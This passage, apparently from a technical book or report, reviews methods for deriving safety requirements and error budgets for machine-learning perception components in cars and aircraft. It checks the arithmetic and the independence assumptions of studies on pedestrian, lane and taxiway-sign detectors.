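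"Detect the lane" is no easier to specify. When roadworks leave an old marking half visible beside the new one, drivers usually know which line to follow, but they could not write a rule that distinguishes the old line's pixels from the new line's.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018) of the University of Waterloo point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that people seem to learn categories such as "pedestrian" partly from rules and partly from examples. Developers use ML because they cannot write the full rule, yet ISO 26262 assumes that a component's safety requirements are complete. Salay and Czarnecki calculated how many of the standard's recommended methods still apply to such components, giving highly recommended methods double weight. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods (such as inspections) and half of the testing methods apply, even if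 people can read the implementation. If there is a specification but people cannot read the model, 97% of the testing methods apply but only 26% of the verification methods do.

### Rules that every correct answer must obey

Salay and Czarnecki propose a partial specification, a formal rule that every correct pair of input and output must satisfy, even if the rule does not determine the output. A function F satisfies the rule if, for every input I:

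if I meets the precondition, then the pair (I, F(I)) meets the postcondition.

A complete specification permits exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial specification permits one or more. Unlike a set of training examples, both cover inputs that nobody has collected.

Engineers can specify a yes-or-no classifier using sufficient or necessary conditions. For a classifier that identifies pedestrians, a sufficient condition is having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up. This covers clear cases but not a wheelchair user or someone half hidden by a van. A necessary condition is being less than 8 feet tall, which rules out a lorry but not a postbox.

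Both rules have exceptions. A shop-window mannequin satisfies the first, and a performer on stilts breaks the second. Salay and Czarnecki qualify both with "high likelihood" and suggest a further rule from context, that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window. Another problem is that "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". One remedy is to describe the body as a jointed wire frame that software can fit to an image, although a model still has to learn part of that description from examples.

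Another kind of rule covers how the output should respond to changes in the input. An invariant is a change g that should leave the output unchanged, so that F(g(I)) = F(I). For example, moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right or adding snow to the scene should not change the answer. An equivariant is a change that should alter the output in a known way, so that F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)). Mirroring a road image, for example, should make the detected lane lines swap sides. These rules are some of the most practical because engineers can test them without knowing the right answer for any image.

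Developers can use partial specifications to generate training images, choose a type of model, penalise violations during training and check outputs in service. The rule that pedestrians are under 8 feet tall can also serve as a fallback when the trained detector has low confidence. The car then treats every object under 8 feet as a pedestrian, which is cautious but still excludes taller objects.

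Salay and Czarnecki would first ask whether the requirement needs ML at all. They argue that engineers cannot fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it using radar or laser sensors. The second requirement is stricter, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. It is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things, but not for one that cannot avoid a collision and must choose between two obstacles. "Obstacle" may also be less clear than Salay and Czarnecki suggest, since a drifting plastic bag might or might not count as one.

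Training alone does not guarantee that a model satisfies even simple rules. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) added logical requirements to a set of driving videos, for example that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Six leading models of the time violated the 243 requirements in more than 90% of cases, according to *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023). Giunchiglia and colleagues then used the requirements to build models that performed better and could not violate them. Such a model could still label a red light green, because that does not break the rule against a light being both.

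Logical rules also make no allowance for error, but every trained detector makes some errors. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) therefore describes safety requirements as constraints that may permit bounded deviations from the truth. For example, about 80% of detections made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Someone then has to decide how much deviation the vehicle can tolerate.

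### An early attempt at a pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), from Bosch and the University of York, tried to answer this in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They start from a requirement on the whole car, that it shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The car's camera takes 30 images a second, and they derive three performance requirements for the detector behind it:

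- When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing. "Close" means within a metre.
- It must not miss any of them in more than 1 in 5 frames.
- It must place each one within 50 centimetres of the true position.

Each number comes with a reason, so a reader can check it. The 50 metres is supposed to be the distance in which a car travelling at 60 km/h stops comfortably, losing 20 km/h every second. The car would stop in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, so it would need only 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres in that time if it didn't brake. The error is harmless here because it makes the requirement stricter than the argument needs, but an error that made the requirement too lenient would have been just as easy to make.

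The second requirement could set an average miss rate or allow only isolated misses. If "1 in 5" is an average, a detector may miss 18 consecutive frames out of the 90 in a three-second approach. At 60 km/h the car covers 10 metres during those 18 frames. Gauerhof and colleagues justify the figure by saying that the next component ignores changes lasting a single frame, so they probably meant to allow only isolated misses.

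They deliberately leave out the requirement that the car should not stop unnecessarily. They do limit the size of the boxes that labellers draw around people, because very large boxes would make an empty road look occupied. But none of the three performance requirements prevents the detector from reporting people who are not there.

They then trained a detector on JAAD, a public set of street videos, and compared both the detector and the data with the requirements. Neither did well. The detector's miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm settings, was 29% for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. They could not test the 1-in-5 requirement because they lacked a suitable processing pipeline. The car was meant for Britain, but the videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and included no pelican crossings, umbrellas or running pedestrians.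 Most of the people in the images were also too close to the car to test detection at 50 metres. Without written requirements, the developers could easily have overlooked these gaps.

### From a vehicle limit to a lane detector

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), also at York, follow a longer chain in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. The car in their study is 1.8 metres wide and keeps itself centred in a 3.7-metre lane on a US highway at a steady 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h). A trained model finds the lane markings in each camera image. A tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the lane centre, and a controller steers.

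| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Allow an error above 0.66 m in the car's lateral position for at most 143 frames in a row (permitted failure probability: 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour) |
| Perception | Do not extrapolate from old markings for more than 0.94 s |
| ML component | Limit position errors, false markings, missed markings and long runs without a detection (four separate requirements) |
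| ML model | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, average squared position error below 0.66 m |

Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct. Recall is the share of real markings that the model finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real.

EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, is a common format for conventional requirements that builds sentences from a condition and a response. In the EARS version, the lane detector must send the detected lane positions to the tracker whenever markings are visible. This sentence sets no limit on position error, so a detector whose positions are a metre out would satisfy it. It also does not state how often the detector may fail or over how many frames to judge it. Shahbeigi and colleagues write component requirements in a new template that adds fields for these details. It extends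 FRET, a template designed for deterministic components. The last column of the table below applies the new template to the position requirement, with an invented context and condition.

| Field | What the engineer writes | Lane detector |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the operating domain where the requirement applies | A motorway in sunshine |
| Condition | What must be true of the input | A lane marking is present |
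| Metric | A measurable quantity linked to the output | Lateral displacement |
| Acceptance criterion | The threshold, with a relation such as "not exceed" | 0.66 m |
| Number of inputs | The stretch of frames to judge | 143 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | How likely a violation may be | A bound based on failure statistics for self-driving components |
| Confidence | When the requirement must hold, for example always or at least 90% of the time | Left for later work |

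An engineer could write most of this as an EARS sentence by hand, but with the template a missing number leaves an empty field, which a reviewer will notice. The last field needs more work because "at least 90% of the time" looks like a second failure rate. An assessor would also want to know how strongly the tests support the failure rate already given.

### Checking the numbers

Shahbeigi and colleagues left out the full derivations for lack of space, so a reader can check only part of the derivation. The car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side of its lane, which makes a tolerance of 0.66 metres plausible, but the paper does not show the calculation. It also does not explain the 143 frames. Later the paper treats 0.94 seconds as 94 frames, which implies 100 frames per second, so 143 frames would last 1.43 seconds. Read literally, the requirement allows an error of any size for that long.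 If the study's maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² applies sideways, a badly steered car could reach the edge of its lane in 0.8 seconds.

The next step converts the hourly limit of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ into a limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a run of 143 frames, again without a derivation. At 100 frames per second, an hour contains about 2,500 non-overlapping runs of that length. If each had a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly 300 times the hourly limit.

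The required accuracy depends on how errors in successive frames are related. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that one error makes the next more likely and use a growth factor of 1.05 per frame. They conclude that the initial failure rate must stay below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. But 1.05 to the power of 143 is about 1,070, and multiplying 0.027 by that gives about 29, which cannot be a probability. Direct multiplication would require an initial rate of about 5.6 × 10⁻¹³.

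There is another way to reach 0.027. Suppose the first frame fails with probability P, the second with 1.05P, the third with 1.05²P and so on, and multiply all 143 probabilities together. The product is P¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³, and it equals 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ when P is 0.027. This is probably what the study did, but the "probabilities" pass 1 after about 75 frames and reach about 28 by the last. Capping them at 1 changes the answer considerably:

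| Assumption about errors in successive frames | Highest permitted initial error rate | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 5% more likely each frame, capped at 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 5% more likely each frame, no cap | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| One initial rate multiplied by 1,070 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ | Almost exactly 1 |

The required accuracy can therefore be almost anything between 0.14 and 1, depending on a growth model for which the study offers no measurements.

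Shahbeigi and colleagues lower the requirement from 0.973 to 0.889, citing "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". This permits about four times as many errors, and they do not say how much of the difference each mitigation covers. Letting validation results influence the threshold is also risky, since the threshold is supposed to be used to judge those results. The 0.889 figure is an engineering judgement and should be presented as one in a safety argument.

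The limit on long runs without a detection is easier to reproduce. The model may report no marking in at most 79.8% of frames, because 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But this calculation assumes that frames are independent, which is the assumption the growth factor was meant to replace. Applying the same growth factor, even with a cap, would lower the limit to about 24%.

Shahbeigi and colleagues say they found the recall and precision thresholds by exploring combinations that satisfy the 0.798 and 0.027 limits. Those limits would also allow a recall of 0.88, so they must have made some further choice. The chosen pair keeps the error rate below 0.027 only if markings appear in fewer than about 29% of inputs, which is unlikely on a marked motorway. If every input contained a marking, the error rate would be about 0.095, which is compatible with an accuracy of 0.889 but not with 0.973.

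The last model requirement sets a threshold of 0.66 metres for a mean squared error, which is measured in square metres. If the intended threshold is 0.66 square metres, the root mean square error could be as high as 0.81 metres, more than the tolerance the requirement is meant to enforce. Even with the right unit, a limit on the average would allow much larger errors on some markings.

Because of these problems, nobody should copy the study's thresholds into another project, though the template and the idea of linking each requirement to the one above are unaffected. Shahbeigi and colleagues also recognise that no rate covers a model's systematic failures. Developers must eliminate these failures and repeat the safety process if validation finds a reproducible one.

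### Misses, false alarms and runs of errors

Both missed and false markings can mislead the tracker. After a miss, the tracker can continue from earlier frames for a while, but a false marking gives it wrong information immediately. If the tracker takes the midpoint between two lines, a false line 1.4 metres too close moves the apparent lane centre by 0.7 metres, which exceeds the tolerance. To keep road debris and fragments of worn paint from counting as markings, Shahbeigi and colleagues set a length threshold of 30 centimetres, which they expect to refine through testing.

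The specification needs a separate limit on consecutive errors because an average error rate doesn't show whether errors occur in a row. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If one detector misses 14 scattered frames in 1,000 and another misses 14 in a row, both have a recall of 98.6%, but only the second causes the crash.

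The York limit on long runs without a detection counts both frames in which the model missed a marking and frames in which there was no marking to find. This makes sense for the tracker, which gets no new information in either case. But training can't make the model detect markings that aren't there, so part of this requirement is an assumption about the road.

In the stop-sign example for the British standards body, Hawkins sets separate requirements for misses, false alarms and position. The detector must find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. False alarms matter because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. Where there is no sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins surely means that the detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of such frames,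 but the wording could also permit false alarms in up to 99% of them. Even on the intended reading, a detector processing 30 frames a second could report a false sign about every three seconds, so the car must wait for several detections before it brakes.

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one threshold for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score for object detectors reflects misses, false alarms and how well predicted boxes overlap true ones. A single number is convenient for comparing models, but like average accuracy it can hide which mistakes a model makes. Hawkins accepts that the applicant must justify why 0.90 satisfies all three requirements. It seems safer to keep the three limits as pass-or-fail tests and use the combined score only to choose among models that pass them all.

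How dangerous an error is depends as much on the situation as on the type of error. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement may not matter, but missing one in the car's path could be fatal. Shahbeigi and colleagues consider a false lane line more dangerous when it is close to the car than when it is further away. In the stopped-vehicle example, a miss counts as hazardous only inside a defined region of interest. Engineers can put such a region into the condition field of the template and set a stricter limit for errors inside it. Another part of the system must then work out where the region is, and an error in that part could make a dangerous miss look harmless.

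### Covering the context one piece at a time

The context field leaves open how many contexts an applicant needs. Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the vehicle's operating domain into partial operational domains (PODs), each describing a specific scenario. They draw each POD as a tree with branches for scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. The model requirements above apply to the first, POD₀. The next may differ only in having rain instead of sunshine, and merging the two gives a tree with both.

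The developers continue until the merged tree contains everything in the operating domain that affects the model. For example, it should include road surface quality but may not need air temperature. They record and tag whatever they leave out so a reviewer can compare the tree with the full domain. If a new partial domain reveals a condition nobody had considered, they update the tree and the requirements. Robustness then means meeting performance requirements in more and more conditions. AMLAS, York's earlier guidance on assuring ML components, instead suggests developing robustness and performance requirements separately.

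Merging partial domains can hide a gap like the minibus detector's missing images of rainy nights, because a tree built from a dry day, a wet day and a dry night appears to cover a wet night too. The requirements should therefore stay linked to the original partial domains. The study's notation does this by pairing each set of requirements with a list of domains. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) addresses combinations more directly by modelling the factors that degrade a sensor's view and how they interact.

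### What existing methods lack

Before the lane study, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) reviewed the literature in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*. They found that most work on requirements and ML is about using AI to manage requirements, and that much of the rest treats the ML component in isolation from the surrounding system. They also criticise AMLAS and SACE, its companion for whole autonomous systems, both of which Hawkins helped write. The two guides explain what an applicant must show but give no detailed method for structuring the requirements, judging whether they are good enough or tracing them to the system's hazards.

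The survey found no agreed formal definition of robustness. Terms used to describe datasets, such as "sufficient" and "correct", were subjective, and the survey found only one framework that supplied a benchmark for them. Vague concepts also affect labels. In one experiment, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with only 81% of their own earlier labels. Common metrics were of limited help because high recall alone does not make a component safe.

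The survey found few practical solutions for traceability. One method linked six kinds of engineering model in a matrix but did not explain the links. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend satisfaction arguments, which explain why meeting the lower-level requirements is enough to meet the one above. The lane study attempts this by attaching a justification to each link. Its table connects the model's accuracy to the vehicle's failure limit without a gap, so a reviewer who checked only that the links exist would approve it. A reviewer would have to work through the justification to find the problem with the 0.889.

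Aviation has a similar gap. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) reports that current guidance does not explain how to derive a component's performance requirements from a quantitative safety objective, which is the highest acceptable average probability of a harmful event.

Two more recent papers address parts of the problem. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) notes that earlier testing checklists and documentation formats do not link requirements to metrics and test results in a way a computer can check, and proposes a way to do so. Such a check could catch a missing test or a failed threshold, but an engineer would still have to judge whether the threshold is right. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) works back from observed failures, treating them as obstacles to the system's goals and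 using them to uncover hidden assumptions. Its test case is an automatic braking system in a driving simulator. Fixing a failure may then mean changing the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirement itself.

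## Deriving performance targets from system safety objectives

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center, also proposes a way to close the gap it found in aviation guidance. It starts from a safety objective for an aircraft and derives the recall that a sign detector must reach. The derivation is short enough to check in full. Its weak point is the assumption that a detector's errors on successive camera images are independent.

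### From a severity class to a budget

Regulatory guidance sets a maximum probability, the quantitative safety objective, for each severity class in a functional hazard assessment. For a minor condition, the FAA allows 10⁻³ per flight hour, or one event in 1,000 hours on average. The usual limits for an airliner are 10⁻⁵ for a major condition, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one.

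The safety objective for a component depends on its role in the system. Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* places the same runway sign classifier at assurance level D if it only announces signs to a pilot, level C if it can also trigger an emergency stop, and level A or B if the aircraft taxis itself.

Engineers divide an objective among the parts of a system with a fault tree, a diagram that leads from a failure condition down through logic gates to the events that could cause it. Suppose an alert fails if either the display or the detector fails, and the objective is a failure probability of at most 10⁻³. Small probabilities roughly add, so the display might get 6 × 10⁻⁴ and the detector 4 × 10⁻⁴. If the designers add a second detector and either one can raise the alert, the detectors' failure probabilities multiply, provided that they fail independently,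 so each detector can be allowed to fail 2% of the time. Engineers can use the tree to check that a division meets the objective, but many divisions will, so they have to choose one.

### Why software has no failure probability, and why a model might

By convention, an aircraft fault tree includes failures of relays and displays but not programming errors. DO-178C deliberately avoids failure probabilities for software and relies instead on the rigour of the development process. Programs don't wear out as relays do, and testing them for rare failures takes too long. Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes on the order of a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years. *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical methods could not demonstrate such low failure rates for life-critical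 software.

Engineers still disagree about whether statistical failure rates should be applied to software. IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, accepts them. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue against them in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, and Littlewood and Strigini defend them in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. The dispute is partly about the Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with a constant chance of failure. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) argues that Daniels and Tudor's counterexamples cannot discredit the process because they do not satisfy its conditions.

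Pai accepts that a trained model with fixed weights is deterministic, but derives a failure probability from the inputs, because chance affects which image arrives next:

P(failure) = the sum, over all inputs x, of e(x) × P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The minibus model that misses every cargo bike would have a failure probability of 0.0005 in the first city and 0.02 in the second, so a failure probability is meaningful only for a specified input distribution.

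This argument is sound, but by the same reasoning a conventional program with a bug would have a failure probability too. The better reason to treat ML differently is the practical one that programmers are expected to fix every bug they find, whereas the developers of a detector accept from the start that it will make some errors. Those errors are also frequent enough to measure.

### The No Entry sign

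Pai adapts the example of an aircraft emergency braking system from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a neural network checks each image for No Entry signs. If it finds one in enough images, the system warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai considers only the warning. The pilot's lookout remains the main protection, so the hazard assessment rates a failure of the warning as minor, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

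The fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, which only makes sense if each taxi operation passes one sign. Over the assumed four-hour flight, the allocation for both signs equals 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, a tenth of the objective.

Pai keeps these budgets but corrects the tree. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. However, an alert can also be missing because the network did not recognise the sign, even when the camera, computer and display all work. Pai therefore classes a missing alert as a malfunction, alongside the opposite error of an alert with no sign present. In the corrected tree, a malfunction can start in the warning display, the braking controller or other hardware, and a wrong answer from the ML component is one cause of a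 controller malfunction. Pai acknowledges that including inadequate ML performance in the tree departs from normal practice. The correction changes no numbers, but it is worthwhile because an engineer who classes a missed sign as lost equipment may add a second copy of the network, which would not help.

### Twelve images and a vote

At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the network has about 1.2 seconds to detect a sign. The aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's assumed three-second reaction and needs another 20 metres to stop. Detection starts at 85 metres at most, which leaves 19 metres. In this time the network processes 12 images, and the software that follows confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection, in any order. The component therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more images.

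If each image has the same miss probability p, independently of the others, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

P(sign not confirmed) = the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

C(12, k) is the number of ways to pick k images out of 12. For a miss rate of p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining terms bring the total to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. A miss rate of 0.124 would just meet the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so Pai's requirement of 0.1 leaves a margin.

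Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution, an approximation suited to rare events, and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with five detections required. Under the binomial formula, this combination fails about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of the time, twice the target.

### From the miss rate to recall and a test set

The failure probability defined above is what ML researchers call the generalisation error, if every wrong answer counts equally. We can't calculate it exactly because the true distribution of images is unknown, but we can estimate it from a representative test set. All the images in this analysis contain a sign, so the error rate is the share of signs missed, and a miss rate of at most 0.1 means a recall of at least 0.9.

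A measured recall of 0.9 could be luck. Pai limits this possibility with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution of the data. For n independent samples, the chance that the measured miss rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most δ, where

δ = 2 × e^(−2nε²), and so n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. These values require 7.601 / 0.000288, or 26,393, samples. If a detector misses 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 0.112. At a miss rate of 0.112, the binomial formula gives about 10⁻⁴, which is half the target.

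The choice of δ is less well founded than the rest. Pai gives it the same order of magnitude as the safety objective, but the objective concerns how often an alert is missing, while δ is the probability that the developers draw a wrong conclusion from a test set. Pai says the sample size is cautious, and a normal approximation with the same ε and δ needs about 6,800 samples. Halving ε would quadruple both sample sizes.

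A further requirement, which limits the proportion of misses in a set of 12 images to 0.187, looks wrong. The limit is the expected proportion plus one standard deviation. It permits two misses, although the vote tolerates six. A detector with the permitted miss rate of 0.1 would exceed two misses in about 11% of sets, even if its errors were independent. The limit may be useful as a warning in testing, but it does not follow from the safety objective.

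### When the images fail together

The 12 images come from one camera within 1.2 seconds, so they show the same sign in the same light, with the same dirt on the lens. The network processes each image without using earlier ones, so it will usually give near-identical images the same answer. If all 12 succeed or fail together, voting does not reduce the chance of a miss. A miss rate of 0.1 per image then gives a 0.1 chance of missing the sign, which is 500 times the target.

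Real errors will fall somewhere between complete independence and complete dependence. One simple model is that the network misses a few signs in every image and makes independent errors on the rest. Each detector in this table has a recall of 0.9:

| Share of signs missed in all 12 images | Chance of missing a sign | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.75 |
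| 1 in 1,000 | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 500 |

A test of recall cannot tell these detectors apart, and only the first two are acceptable.

The independence assumption also makes strict targets look easy to meet. If the aircraft taxied itself and a missed sign could be catastrophic, the target would fall by a factor of a million to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The binomial formula would still permit a miss rate of 0.016 per image, or a recall of 98.4%, which few people would accept as the basis of an aircraft's safety case.

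*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023), which uses a fault tree for a car's braking system, also assumes that detection results are independent over time. The York lane study modelled dependence with a growth factor but had no measurements to support that factor.

Pai concedes that the images are not independent but says the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements. Verification must then use realistic, correlated data. Pai also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, and that the requirements meet the objective "by construction", so any component that satisfies them should be safe enough.

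This reply works for the requirement that the whole component miss fewer than 2 in 10,000 signs, because correlated errors will show up as missed signs if developers test complete approaches to real signs. It does not work for the recall requirement, because a detector can meet that requirement on perfectly realistic data and still be 50 times too dangerous, as the table shows. A recall of 0.9 is also not strictly necessary. A detector that always fails to find the sign in the first six images, when it is small, and always finds it in the last six has a recall of only 0.5 but never misses a sign altogether.

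The developers therefore have to verify the sign-level target directly, which takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure for 95% confidence. The sample-size calculation already requires 26,393 independent samples. Because twelve consecutive images from one approach are not independent, strict compliance could require almost as many approaches as samples. If the developers recorded 26,393 complete approaches, they could use the same data to demonstrate the sign-level target, provided that the component missed at most one sign. They would then no longer need the binomial model for verification, though it would still give the network's designers an initial target.

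### The missing false alarms

Pai's derivation covers only approaches where a sign is present, so it sets no limit on false alarms. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic and plans to extend the model. The gap is awkward because a false alert was the only malfunction the original hazard assessment listed.

It also leaves the six-image threshold without a justification. If only misses count, the best rule is to confirm a sign after a single detection. The next table adds an invented false-detection rate of 5% per image, again with independent errors:

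| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest permitted miss rate per image | Chance of a false alert in 12 images without a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 0.124 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 0.083 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

An aircraft passes many more stretches of taxiway without a No Entry sign than with one, so even a small chance of a false alert on each stretch adds up. The threshold and the two error limits have to be chosen together, which requires a budget for each kind of malfunction.

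### Working upwards from the trained model

Pai's method starts from the aircraft and derives a number that the model must reach. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, instead estimate the reliability of a classifier that has already been trained. They start with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs that the classifier will receive in use. They measure reliability as the probability of misclassification per random input, which is the same weighted sum as Pai's failure probability.

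The estimate takes four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough for every input in a cell to have the same correct label.
2. Estimate from operational data how likely the next input is to fall in each cell.
3. Sample inputs within each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results.

A test set checks only single points, whereas this method also checks the region around each one and gives more weight to the inputs that occur most often. In a demonstration with two input variables and 62,500 cells, the unweighted average error over all cells was 0.0030. The weighted estimate was higher, at 0.0049, because the errors lay near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were also most common.

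The classifier's error on the test set was much higher, at 0.018. There is reason to doubt the lower estimate, although Dong and colleagues treat it as the more informative one. They assume that their dataset follows the operational profile, and if the test set does too, its error rate already estimates the same probability. One likely cause of the gap is that most cells contain no labelled data. The method gives each of these cells the label that the classifier predicts most often there, so a cell that the classifier consistently gets wrong counts as correct. The published upper confidence bound of 0.0049 also seems too low. It fits the other figures only if the value listed as a variance is a standard deviation; otherwise the bound should be about 0.009.

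Images make this harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a simulated underwater inspection robot, Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the profile in that smaller space and tested only a random selection of cells. They list seven assumptions in all and accept that some, such as independence between the cells' estimates, are hard to justify.

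An applicant needs both methods because they address different questions. Dong and colleagues themselves use a fault tree to find the error rate the underwater robot can tolerate. They suggest basing the overall target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but found that such data may be lacking. Their measure treats successive inputs as independent, so on its own it does not cover 12 consecutive misses.

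### A car maker's alternative

ISO/PAS 8800 is meant to help car makers with AI components, but Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, argue that it starts too late because it presupposes that someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to turn the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the component. They find that ISO 21448 calls for this step but is vague about how to do it. ISO 26262 calls for developers to resolve every error they find, which is impossible for a perception system because it will always miss something.

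The gap does little harm while a driver supervises the car. Engineers can limit the steering force so that the driver can correct any mistake, and show by road testing that the system loses its lane less than, say, once in 1,000 hours. Pai's target is similarly achievable because the pilot is the main protection. The framework comes from BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away.

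Werling and colleagues begin with the injury rate of human drivers and require the system to beat it by a margin. They then give each hazardous scenario a share of the permitted risk:

injury rate = scenario rate × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

In their main example, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle stopped partly in the lane. This happens once every 50 hours, a collision is certain unless the system reacts, and one collision in ten is fatal. With a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the system may fail to react in at most 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters. Demonstrating this for the complete car would take about two million encounters without a failure.

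They therefore test the components separately and calculate the failure probability of the whole system from the results. The car brakes if at least two of its three sensor channels (camera, radar and lidar) detect the obstacle. Suppose the channels fail 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 trials each. Adding one failure and two trials to each result gives cautious failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the channels fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate.

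The result is still 22 times the budget of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A misprint later in the framework hides this by giving the three estimates as 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³. With those values, the vote would fail in only 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters and appear to meet the budget.

Werling and colleagues describe each significant uncertainty with a "safety performance variable", such as the distance at which a channel first locates the obstacle accurately. This goes beyond a pass-or-fail score for each channel, because a late detection can count as a collision at lower speed instead of a total failure. A network of conditional probabilities links these variables to common causes. Rain, for example, shortens the detection distance and lengthens the braking distance, so treating the two as independent would underestimate the risk.

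A simulation then draws many random encounters from this network and adds up the injuries. In the example, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a rate of 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the human rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for all scenarios together. Finally, a sensitivity analysis is used to find the inputs that contribute most to the risk. In this case the main input was the car's own speed, so the remedy was to leave the detectors unchanged and limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

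This approach accounts for dependence better than a binomial formula does, and it tests the whole system against the objective, using the components' measured performance as an input. Werling and colleagues say their numbers are illustrative, so the numbers are not evidence of how safe BMW's car is. The approach also suits a manufacturer that controls the entire vehicle better than a supplier that needs a fixed target before training begins. For early planning, Werling and colleagues fall back on provisional budgets and simple fault trees, much like Pai's.

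Even here, dependence between rare failures remains hard to rule out. BMW's engineers use different types of sensor and train the channels on separate datasets to make joint failures less likely. But if one encounter in 10,000 made two channels fail at once, the vote would fail about ten times as often as calculated. A test of 1,000 trials would have only about a 10% chance of including such an encounter.

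## Requirements on robustness, timing and data

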